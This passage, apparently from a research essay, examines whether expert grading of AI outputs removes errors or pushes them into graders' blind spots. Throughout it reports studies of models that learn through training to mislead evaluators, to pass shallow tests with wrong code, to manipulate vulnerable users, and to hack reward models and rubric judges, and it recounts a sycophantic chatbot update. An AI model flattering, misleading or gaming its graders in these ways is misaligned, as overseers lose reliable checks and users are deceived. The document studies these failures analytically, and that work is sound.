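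The referees caught all of this. They also caught a subtler error in ChatGPT's proof for problem 5. The proof cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows for exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty in the problem. All three referees rejected the proof, though Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. This is good evidence that expert grading can remove errors that would fool almost anyone else.

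It's less clear that an expert would find such a gap in a few minutes. Someone who sampled steps at random from a proof like the one for problem 8 would mostly have landed on detailed, correct ones. The referees found the hard step missing because they knew where it had to be. That takes knowledge of the problem as well as the field, and time to use it. Still, Tao says terrible mathematicians dwell on easy steps and rush the hard one, so AI hadn't completely broken the signal. A grader who learns to look for this imbalance has a useful new sign of quality, at least until training teaches the model to write more about the hard step.

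We can't conclude from this pattern that training on approval moved the errors into the hard steps. A model that can prove the easy steps but not the hard ones will produce the same imbalance, whoever graded it. The prompt may also have contributed. In the prompt it supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI asked for a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement and told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. These instructions may encourage a model to cite a theorem that doesn't exist. The university teams' systems reported several times that their proofs were incomplete, including on problems 4 and 5.

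The referees sometimes disagreed. One called a proof for problem 1 essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, though both thought the mathematics was correct. They debated whether to reject a proof for problem 8 or ask for major revisions. It relied on a result it wrongly attributed to the literature, but they thought the result was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how one might prove it. One of the three referees on ChatGPT's proof for problem 10 placed it between major revisions and rejection. In each case they disagreed about how serious the faults were, and nobody passed a proof that a colleague failed. However, specialists in the same small field may well share a blind spot, so their agreement can't rule one out.

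The exercise also doesn't give a false positive rate. Estimating one would require searching the 17 accepted proofs for errors by a stricter method, such as translating them into a language in which a computer can check every step. The search might start with a proof for problem 6. One referee found no errors in it but warned that its technical arguments were tangled enough to make it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". The search might also cover any proofs accepted with minor revisions, which counted as a pass. The organisers told referees to ask for minor revisions if they were so confident that a competent mathematician could fix an error that they wouldn't need to see the correction. That rule is sensible for a journal, but like smell, it relies on the judgment that a sound strategy makes local errors repairable.

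Some correct proofs made a poor impression. One referee said that a proof for problem 6 followed the human solution "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", but all three referees found it complete. Klowden and Tao call such proofs "odorless" because they establish the result but give the reader little insight. The organisers had protected them with a rule that no comprehensible, correct solution should be rated below minor revisions, however badly written. Graders who pick the better of two answers have no such rule. If they mark down correct proofs for being odorless, a wrong proof with a persuasive explanation can win more often than a correct one.

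The four systems used models that were public in May 2026, so the number of rejected proofs is a poor guide to what newer models would get wrong. Better models will presumably make fewer errors that a referee can find in half a day, but that doesn't mean they will also make fewer errors that take a week to find.

### Searching for one thing and missing another

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules, small lumps that can be cancerous, in five sets of lung scans. The last set also contained an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five frames. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they had spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the frames that contained it, and eye tracking showed that twelve of them had looked straight at it.

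Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. The gorilla may have been harder to notice because it was dark and the nodules were bright. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, reports that people in laboratory experiments notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are looking for.

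Radiologists have no reason to search for a gorilla, so a study by Garg and colleagues, which Hults and colleagues describe, is more informative about grading. In routine readings of MRI scans from 60 patients who all had lesions, brain specialists missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were instructed to look for that particular kind of lesion missed them in 4.5 patients on average. Since every patient had lesions, we can't tell whether the instructions would also have led the radiologists to see lesions in healthy people. A rubric gives a grader similar instructions, so it can probably improve detection of the errors it names.

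But instructions also draw attention away from other things. Hults and colleagues mention a case in which twelve ophthalmologists had to rule out a malignant melanoma, and eleven of them missed signs of iron poisoning from a piece of metal.

Hults and colleagues found only 14 experimental papers on medicine, and most couldn't establish that inattentional blindness, rather than some other lapse, caused the misses. The cause matters less to a developer than to a psychologist, since the grader approves the error either way. Hults and colleagues also describe the evidence from outside medicine on whether experts notice more than novices as mixed and mostly based on small samples. One of the larger studies simulated a traffic stop, and 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. So experience seems to help when the unexpected thing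 is relevant to the job.

### Drafts that are usually right

When physicians review replies to patients drafted by AI, their task is closer to reading a model's polished answer. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians. The physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and failures to recognise a possible blood clot and a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child.

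At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Just five dealt with the error in the child's case, where the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or nine at most, sent each faulty draft unchanged. So at least four of those who missed each error had edited the draft and left the error in place. Someone who saw only their edits might have taken them as proof of careful review.

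The physicians knew enough to catch these errors, since any primary care doctor would know that some of the child's symptoms called for urgent care. The researchers suspect that the good drafts had made them less careful. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were fine, and 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the AI. But the experiment had only 20 participants, and the published accounts mention no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the AI's drafts and how much from ordinary haste. The physicians were also trying to get through their messages, whereas a grader's whole job is to judge.

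If fewer errors do make readers less careful, the arithmetic in the previous section overestimated how well experts catch errors, because it held their approval rates fixed while the model improved. In that section's harmful case, the share of wrong answers fell from 60% to 25% after two rounds of selection, which is close to the 22% of drafts that were faulty in the physicians' set. Graders who see mostly good answers could begin to miss errors they would have caught earlier, while the remaining errors also became harder to see.

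Another experiment compared readers with different amounts of experience, which makes it more useful for the question of novices and experts. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

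| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced group got 80.2% of the mammograms wrong, compared with 54.5% for the most experienced. A developer who compared the groups only on cases where the AI was right would conclude that experience made hardly any difference. Hiring the most experienced radiologists instead of the least experienced would have cut mistakes on the wrong suggestions by about a third, but would still have left many errors for training to reward.

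The researchers chose when the supposed AI would be wrong, so these percentages don't apply to real screening. The wrong suggestions also hadn't been selected to persuade radiologists. Errors that remained after many rounds of selection for radiologists' approval would presumably be harder to catch.

### Testers who felt that something was off

An expert's quick impression can also be right when every measurement looks good. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

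OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

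In this case, users' approval rewarded an error that at least some experts sensed. The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines for its models well, and they had long conversations with the model instead of rating single replies. Their expertise and the long conversations probably both helped, because a reply that is pleasantly supportive on its own can become alarming when it is the tenth in a row.

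The testers were only partly successful. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. A vague unease is hard to weigh against favourable user data, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have backed it up. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, after the fact, and doesn't say how many testers were uneasy or how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. If that happens often, being right this time is weaker evidence that they can spot problems.

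OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions from testers, even when user tests look good. Using these impressions to check the finished model is safer than using them as a reward, because the model hasn't had thousands of chances to learn what satisfies the testers. The protection is incomplete, though, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until the testers stop feeling uneasy is also selecting for their approval, but over far fewer rounds.

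## Evidence from models trained on human approval

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update does not report how many errors GPT-4o made before and after it. To measure how training on human approval changes a model's errors, researchers need people to judge the same model before and after training, on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues did this for reading and programming tasks, with 150 hours of human evaluation. Another group has since found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues trained their models, and these faults affect the reading results much more than the programming ones.

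### Two tasks and a stopwatch

In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Groups of three to five people without a time limit had established the right answer. The other option was the wrong answer that had tempted the most people.

Wen and colleagues taught the format to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with 531 examples, then trained it against each of two reward models in separate runs. The "task-specific" one imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one.

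In the programming task, a small coding model wrote Python solutions to competition problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human judgments of such programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators worked. Because the evaluators typically wrote and ran two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward matched an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators). During the programming training, a computer therefore checked roughly what people would have checked, and no person approved any programs.

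The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programming evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. All earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had dropped ten people from each group after a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. Those who remained were probably more careful than typical paid raters.

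| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and training made its wrong answers to those questions much more convincing.

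Even before the model was trained, the evaluators were wrong on the reading task more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes about 15 minutes, so in three minutes they could read only part of the passage and had to rely heavily on the argument. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

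The published figures also make it possible to work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approved answers are either correct or wrong. Evaluators' mistakes are either wrong answers they approved or correct answers they rejected. Adding approval to mistakes therefore counts the approved wrong answers twice and every correct answer once, which gives

wrong answers approved = (approval + evaluators' mistakes − correctness) / 2

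with everything measured as a share of all answers. For the general reward, the changes were +9.4, +7.4 and −1.8 points, so approved wrong answers rose by 9.3 points. That is practically the whole rise in approval. If correctness is treated as unchanged in the other two cases, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points in reading with the task-specific reward and about 14 points in programming. Counting the wrong answers that evaluators approved as blind-spot errors, this is a net rise, and not just a change in the mix.

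Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had stopped trying. In the reading task, evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. However, with only ten evaluators, the programming result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

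A control experiment suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were responsible for the rise in the false positive rate. The researchers retrained the models, rewarding only truly correct answers, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the model had not been trained to make its explanations persuasive.

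### The mistakes that disappeared and the ones that stayed

The programming evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash in unusual cases, for example by asking for the item after the last one in a list. In a problem about a magician shuffling cups, the starting model's program contained this kind of mistake, and the evaluators spotted it easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no mistake of this kind, and it passed both tests the evaluators wrote.

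Wen and colleagues repeatedly found that wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training, but could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests after it. One evaluator was 100% sure that a program was correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the problem's own tests. The starting model's attempt passed none of the problem's tests, so a developer might call this progress, but nobody would have used the earlier program.

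The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one problem, the program had to determine whether two parallel lines could cover a set of points, with each line passing through at least one point. The starting model's program passed 58.1% of the tests, but its structure was clear enough for evaluators to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. Its logic was so tangled that evaluators resorted to writing three tests of their own, and it passed them all.

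The published code contains a likely reason. If there are exactly three points, the program answers "Yes" without checking them, which is right unless all three are on one line. Someone inventing a test by hand will probably use only a few points, so this shortcut would often pass.

The reward came from running the program, so the model can't have earned more by writing code that confuses people. The code must have become harder to read as a side effect of something else, such as shortcuts for simple cases or a limit on the length of programs. Errors can therefore become harder for expert graders to see even if training never rewards hiding them.

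In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. One argument about open-access journals included made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made them easier to recognize as faulty. After training, the arguments were consistent, and their errors about cause and effect were subtler. A hurried reader is most likely to notice inconsistency and nonsense, while checking whether a claim is in the passage takes longer.

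Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method works almost perfectly on "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. That model may have no internal sign that these programs are wrong, since selection for passing simple tests doesn't require one. This is only a guess, because a better detector might still find such a sign.

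### Stories that stopped after 482 tokens

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the reading task with the general reward, intending to build on it. At first they got the same pattern, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But they noticed that about 98% of a trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that the original researchers had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

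A probable explanation is in the code, which cut every story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and estimated that for 86–88% of the questions the model didn't get enough of the story to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could not tell true claims about the story from invented ones.

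In most cases, then, the model couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing. If the original trained model also gave nearly the same letter every time, as seems likely, the evaluators were mostly reading arguments for an answer that had little to do with the story, rather than one that came from misunderstanding it.

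Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and justifying it afterwards, and their new prompts described a system that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

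To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. They conclude that reward hacking had disappeared even here, because they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition is rather narrow, since a reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still a poor guide to what the developer wants. The comparison shows that access to the story made most of the difference to accuracy. It doesn't explain why accuracy fell slightly in the original setup, because they never tested the new model and the new prompts separately.

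### The reply

The original researchers replied that the flaws in their reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is flawed. They added that they hadn't prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. They defended leaving out the story by arguing that real graders with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, and that earlier experiments had also kept the full text from judges. They defended cutting stories short by pointing out that popular training software routinely shortens inputs. They said the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't.

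The argument about graders is reasonable up to a point. People do approve claims about documents they haven't read properly, and a physician with four minutes is in a similar position. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations. The reward model had neither, and it also had less help than the evaluators in the final test, who could at least look at the passage.

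The defence of shortening the model's own input is weaker. A developer who wants correct answers about a document will try to let the model read it, and Llama 2 could have taken in about eight times as much text as it was given. If the model can't find the right answer, the experiment can't show whether training would have favoured that answer or a persuasive wrong one.

Wen and colleagues also presented their setup as standard, and readers could hardly have known about these limits. An appendix leaves the story out of its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves the story out of the list for the trained model, which did see the beginning of the story.

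### What is left of the reading result

The human measurements in the reading task still stand. People who didn't know which version of the model they were judging approved many more wrong answers from the trained version, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study. The persuasion learned from a reward model also worked on these people, even though they had the passage in front of them and the reward model hadn't learned from them.

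The experiment shows what happens when neither the model nor the judge has access to the truth. Such situations exist but aren't typical, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that ordinary training on approval would have this effect, or one of this size.

The control experiment slightly supports the original study. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, the reading model became more accurate. If it was given the same shortened stories, it must still have been able to learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from how people had worded the options. The imperfect reward models did little to reward such learning.

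The corrected run is encouraging for expert grading. The model became far more accurate with a judge who could check answers against the source, which is much of what developers hope to get from an expert. But the improvement can't all be attributed to the judge, because the model was also reading the full story for the first time.

The corrected run also did not have people judge the 28% of answers that were still wrong after training, which is the most important measurement for the mix of errors. Those errors may have been easy to spot, or they may have been the ones with the best arguments. Total errors fell from 51% to 28%, so approved wrong answers could have become a much larger share of the errors without becoming more common. For example, if people had approved 40% of the wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, approved errors would have gone from 20.4% to 19.6% of all answers.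 The results are compatible with such a shift and also with no change in the mix.

### What is left of the programming result

The programming task had milder versions of the same problems. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have taught the model to write dense programs, which are harder for people to check. They ran only small exploratory tests on this task and didn't retrain the model without the limits. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect.

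The length limit plausibly explains the unreadable code, since the reward itself can't. It may also have penalised some correct programs. If a correct solution needs 500 tokens, the model can't finish it, and an unfinished program usually fails even the simplest test. A short program that handles only the simple cases will then win, although no grader prefers it.

On problems with short solutions, a correct program always got the full reward because it passed every test, including the two simplest. Wrong programs could at best get the same reward. As the arithmetic of selection showed, equal rewards leave the ratio of correct programs to undetected wrong ones unchanged on any single problem, so it may seem puzzling that wrong programs gained so much more than correct ones.

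The likely explanation is that the model couldn't solve most of the problems. When Chandna and colleagues tested the released starting model, it was right about 35% of the time. If a problem is too hard for the model, nearly all its programs are wrong, so training can only replace wrong programs that fail simple tests with wrong programs that pass them. Approval then rises but correctness doesn't. This would happen even if graders approved every correct program they saw.

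If this explanation is right, the danger depends as much on how hard the questions are as on how good the graders are. Filtering out visible errors mostly helps when the model can answer correctly, but on questions beyond its ability it leaves errors that the graders can't see, unless the graders also reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know.

The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, but its reward was deliberately limited to two simple tests, which imitate the checking a student could do in ten minutes. A developer who had all 34 tests would use them, and the control experiment did so with better results. The experiment also involved only one small model from 2023 or 2024. Current models would solve many of these problems, though the same effect could still occur on harder ones.

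### Approval from users

The critics accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, and one of them had already studied this. Williams and Carroll (2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

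A low average rate of misleading answers can hide a model that consistently misleads a small group of users. Suppose a model misleads all the vulnerable users and nobody else. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will find two bad ones on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none. Expert graders could have a similar weakness if most of them know a field well but a few questions cover topics within it that none of them knows. A model that can recognise those topics could learn to bluff only on them. The analogy is loose, though, because the simulated users rewarded what pleased them, whereas experts are at least trying to reward what is true.

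The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is an example from a real product. The update that produced it included a reward based on users' ratings, but according to OpenAI it also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reward contributed. Chandna and colleagues agree that feedback from users has caused such problems, but they think the evidence is much weaker for the judgments of paid annotators, the category that includes expert grading.

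### From students with ten minutes to experts

Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' expertise. They list this as a limitation and recommend testing more and less capable people. They once call their recruits "expert human subjects", but the programmers were students, and the reading task didn't need specialist knowledge. Any conclusion about physicians or lawyers is therefore an extrapolation.

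It assumes, first, that experts miss some errors under the conditions in which they grade. The physicians who left serious errors in drafted replies make this plausible. But experts may not miss the errors that fooled the evaluators in these experiments. People without a time limit had found the right answers to the reading questions, so a reader with an hour could presumably have caught most of the wrong ones. Training against that reader would select among the errors they still missed, and these experiments do not show what those would be.

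The training signal also has to miss the errors that experts miss. In the programming task it did, because the researchers designed the reward to check what their evaluators checked. A developer who uses experts normally trains against a judge model or a rubric, which has weaknesses of its own. If the judge approves an error that experts would catch, the model may learn that error, but an expert audit has a good chance of finding it. Errors stay hidden when both the judge and the experts approve them. The reading task suggests that crude reward models and hurried people, at least, can approve many of the same errors.

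Something must also make the model favour these errors over correct answers, or it must have no correct answers to give. The corrected reading run suggests that when a model can find the truth and the judge can check it, training mostly favours the truth, so expert grading is likely to work well on such questions. The programming result is a better guide to questions that the model can't yet answer and that an expert can check only partly. AI companies presumably want experts for many questions of this kind, because they can grade the easy ones more cheaply without them.

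Even if all of this holds, the numbers don't transfer to experts. The student evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of wrong answers before training. If experts approved 10%, the model would less often produce errors that they approve, so training would reinforce fewer of them, and correct answers would make up more of what it rewards. But the approval rate for wrong answers would also have more room to rise. An 18-point increase among students is compatible with a tiny increase among experts or a larger one, and the study doesn't show which is more likely.

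One small piece of evidence involves real experts. In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide from titles and abstracts which studies belonged in a review of methods for establishing causes of death. For each of the 1,346 articles on which the model disagreed with the reviewers' verified decisions, an expert read the model's reasoning and wrote down what was wrong with it. The researchers then trained a smaller model on the results. It was competitive at screening with the other models they tested, and it more often kept ambiguous studies for people to review.

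Some of those ambiguous studies presumably didn't belong in the review, so expert feedback may have removed clear errors more thoroughly than ambiguous ones, leaving a mix that is harder to judge. Keeping ambiguous studies could equally be sensible caution, since people go on to check the studies that the model keeps. The smaller model also learned by imitating reasoning and written corrections, not from rewards for approval. Experts may also recognise ambiguous errors but find them difficult to teach.

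## What happened when the judge was made stronger

Some groups have trained models against weaker and stronger language models as judges, which is the closest work so far to a direct comparison of novice and expert graders. Their results are evidence about whether a better judge leaves fewer errors of the same kinds or pushes the model towards errors that the better judge also misses.

Researchers use models as judges mainly because of cost. The effects are often small, so measuring them takes tens of thousands of verdicts, with new ones needed at every stage of training. A model judge can supply these cheaply and under identical conditions. Researchers can also use an even stronger model as the reference and count how often the training judge's verdicts differ from the reference's.

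But a stronger model doesn't differ from a weaker one the way an expert differs from a novice. A cardiologist knows far more about the heart than a layperson but may read just as hastily, while a larger model tends to be somewhat better at everything. Model judges also fall for tricks that would fool no human reader. And a judge and the model it trains have often learned from similar text, so they may share misconceptions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study that used a weaker model to judge a stronger one, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) warn that humans overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in qualitatively different ways. The experiments can therefore show whether a stronger judge moves errors in a particular set-up, but not which errors would get past a panel of physicians.

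### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that several later studies copied. They used a large reward model in place of human graders and treated its scores as the true reward. A model used this way is called a *gold judge*. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold judge. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold judge's score.

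The score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the gold judge's score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constant α determines how much the model gains from early optimization, and β determines how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. For the simpler method of writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the curve was R(d) = d × (α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this second formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

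In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while β was smaller for larger models. The first curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R equals β × d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20. The score still falls after the peak, as it does for any β above zero. On this evidence, a better judge raises the peak and delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

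Gao and colleagues show that if the small reward model's scores were the true reward plus independent random noise, then under simple assumptions more optimization would always raise the true reward, though by less than the scores rose. The true reward fell instead, so the reward models' errors must have been more systematic. This fits the earlier finding that random grading mistakes do little harm and consistent ones do a lot.

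The amount of data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely did better than chance. That is a problem for a developer who hires experts. At an hour per comparison and $400 an hour, 2,000 comparisons cost $800,000, which would buy many more judgments from laypeople. The threshold comes from reward models built on GPT-3 and could well be different now. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of data.

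The shape of the curve seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts stand in for the true reward. But such a curve combines all errors into one score, and two models with the same gold score could have made quite different mistakes. Finding out whether the mix of errors changes requires looking at individual verdicts.

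### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at individual verdicts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, in two runs on medical questions and two on science questions. A judge model graded the answers to each question using a rubric specific to that question. In each subject, the two runs differed only in the judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, as the strong one. The rubrics were generated automatically, so the experiment tests the effect of better judges but not of expert criteria.

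The researchers checked the judges against a *reference panel* of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's came from how they interpreted the criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject, with each criterion counted by its weight:

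exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%. Criteria the judge had already credited at the previous check don't count, because the rate is meant to capture what the model is currently learning.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
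|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved, according to the panel. In medicine, two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave better answers overall, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

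The rate is an imperfect measure of exploitation because it can rise even if the model has learned no new way to earn undeserved credit. The model writes new answers for each check, so some credits appear and disappear by luck, and these accidents make up more of the new credit once the model stops improving. HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians, provides other evidence that the weak judge did harm. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached about 32% and stayed there.

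The meaning of the remaining 15–28% is less clear. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Requiring the panel to be unanimous gave 80.5 and 80.3. By this test, the strong judge is about as good as the panel checking it, so when they disagree, the panel may be wrong. The answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show how well the strong judge or the panel would do on answers that training had optimized.

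### Fewer wrong credits in the same proportions

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected, and sorted them by how the judge had gone wrong. Suppose a rubric for the earlier painkiller question requires a warning that ibuprofen can injure the kidneys when combined with both ramipril and a diuretic. In 36% of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of the criterion, which here would be an answer that mentions only ramipril. In 35%, it read a missing point into the answer, which here would mean reading the warning into a recommendation for a kidney test that gives no reason. In the other 29%, it accepted a general remark because the topic was right, which here would be a remark about drug interactions.

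The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly identical. These proportions also hardly changed during training or between medicine and science.

This counts against the idea that a stronger judge leaves a different kind of error. In the arithmetic of selection, errors in the blind spot came to dominate because the experts caught some types of error far more often than others. If a judge instead catches six sevenths of every type, 700 wrong credits fall to 100 and each type's share of the errors stays the same. The strong judge seems to have improved roughly evenly across types. Training also did not concentrate the errors in the type that most easily got past the judge, as it might have if one type had given the model a clear advantage.

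However, the sorting could have hidden a shift that would matter a great deal to patients. GPT-5.4 was told to describe each failure in one sentence without mentioning the topic, the medical condition or any specific advice, so the descriptions cover only the logical form of the judge's mistake. Suppose that 600 of the weak judge's 700 wrong credits concerned common warnings and 100 concerned rare drug interactions, while 20 of the strong judge's 100 concerned common warnings and 80 concerned rare interactions. The share of rare interactions would have risen from 14% to 80%. But a judge can give credit when an answer meets only half a criterion, whether the criterion concerns a common warning or a rare interaction, so both sets might still divide 36, 35 and 29.

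The categories also seem to come from grouping all the cases together, and about seven eighths of those cases were the weak judge's. A type of failure peculiar to the strong judge could easily have ended up inside a broader category. A wrong credit also entered the data only if all three panel members rejected it, so the data are missing the errors that fooled even one of them, which are the errors most like an expert's blind spot.

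Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, didn't need a panel, because the questions were school-level arithmetic problems with known answers. Wang trained two very small models against judges that saw only the problem and the proposed solution. For the smaller model and three judges from the Qwen2.5 family, the results were:

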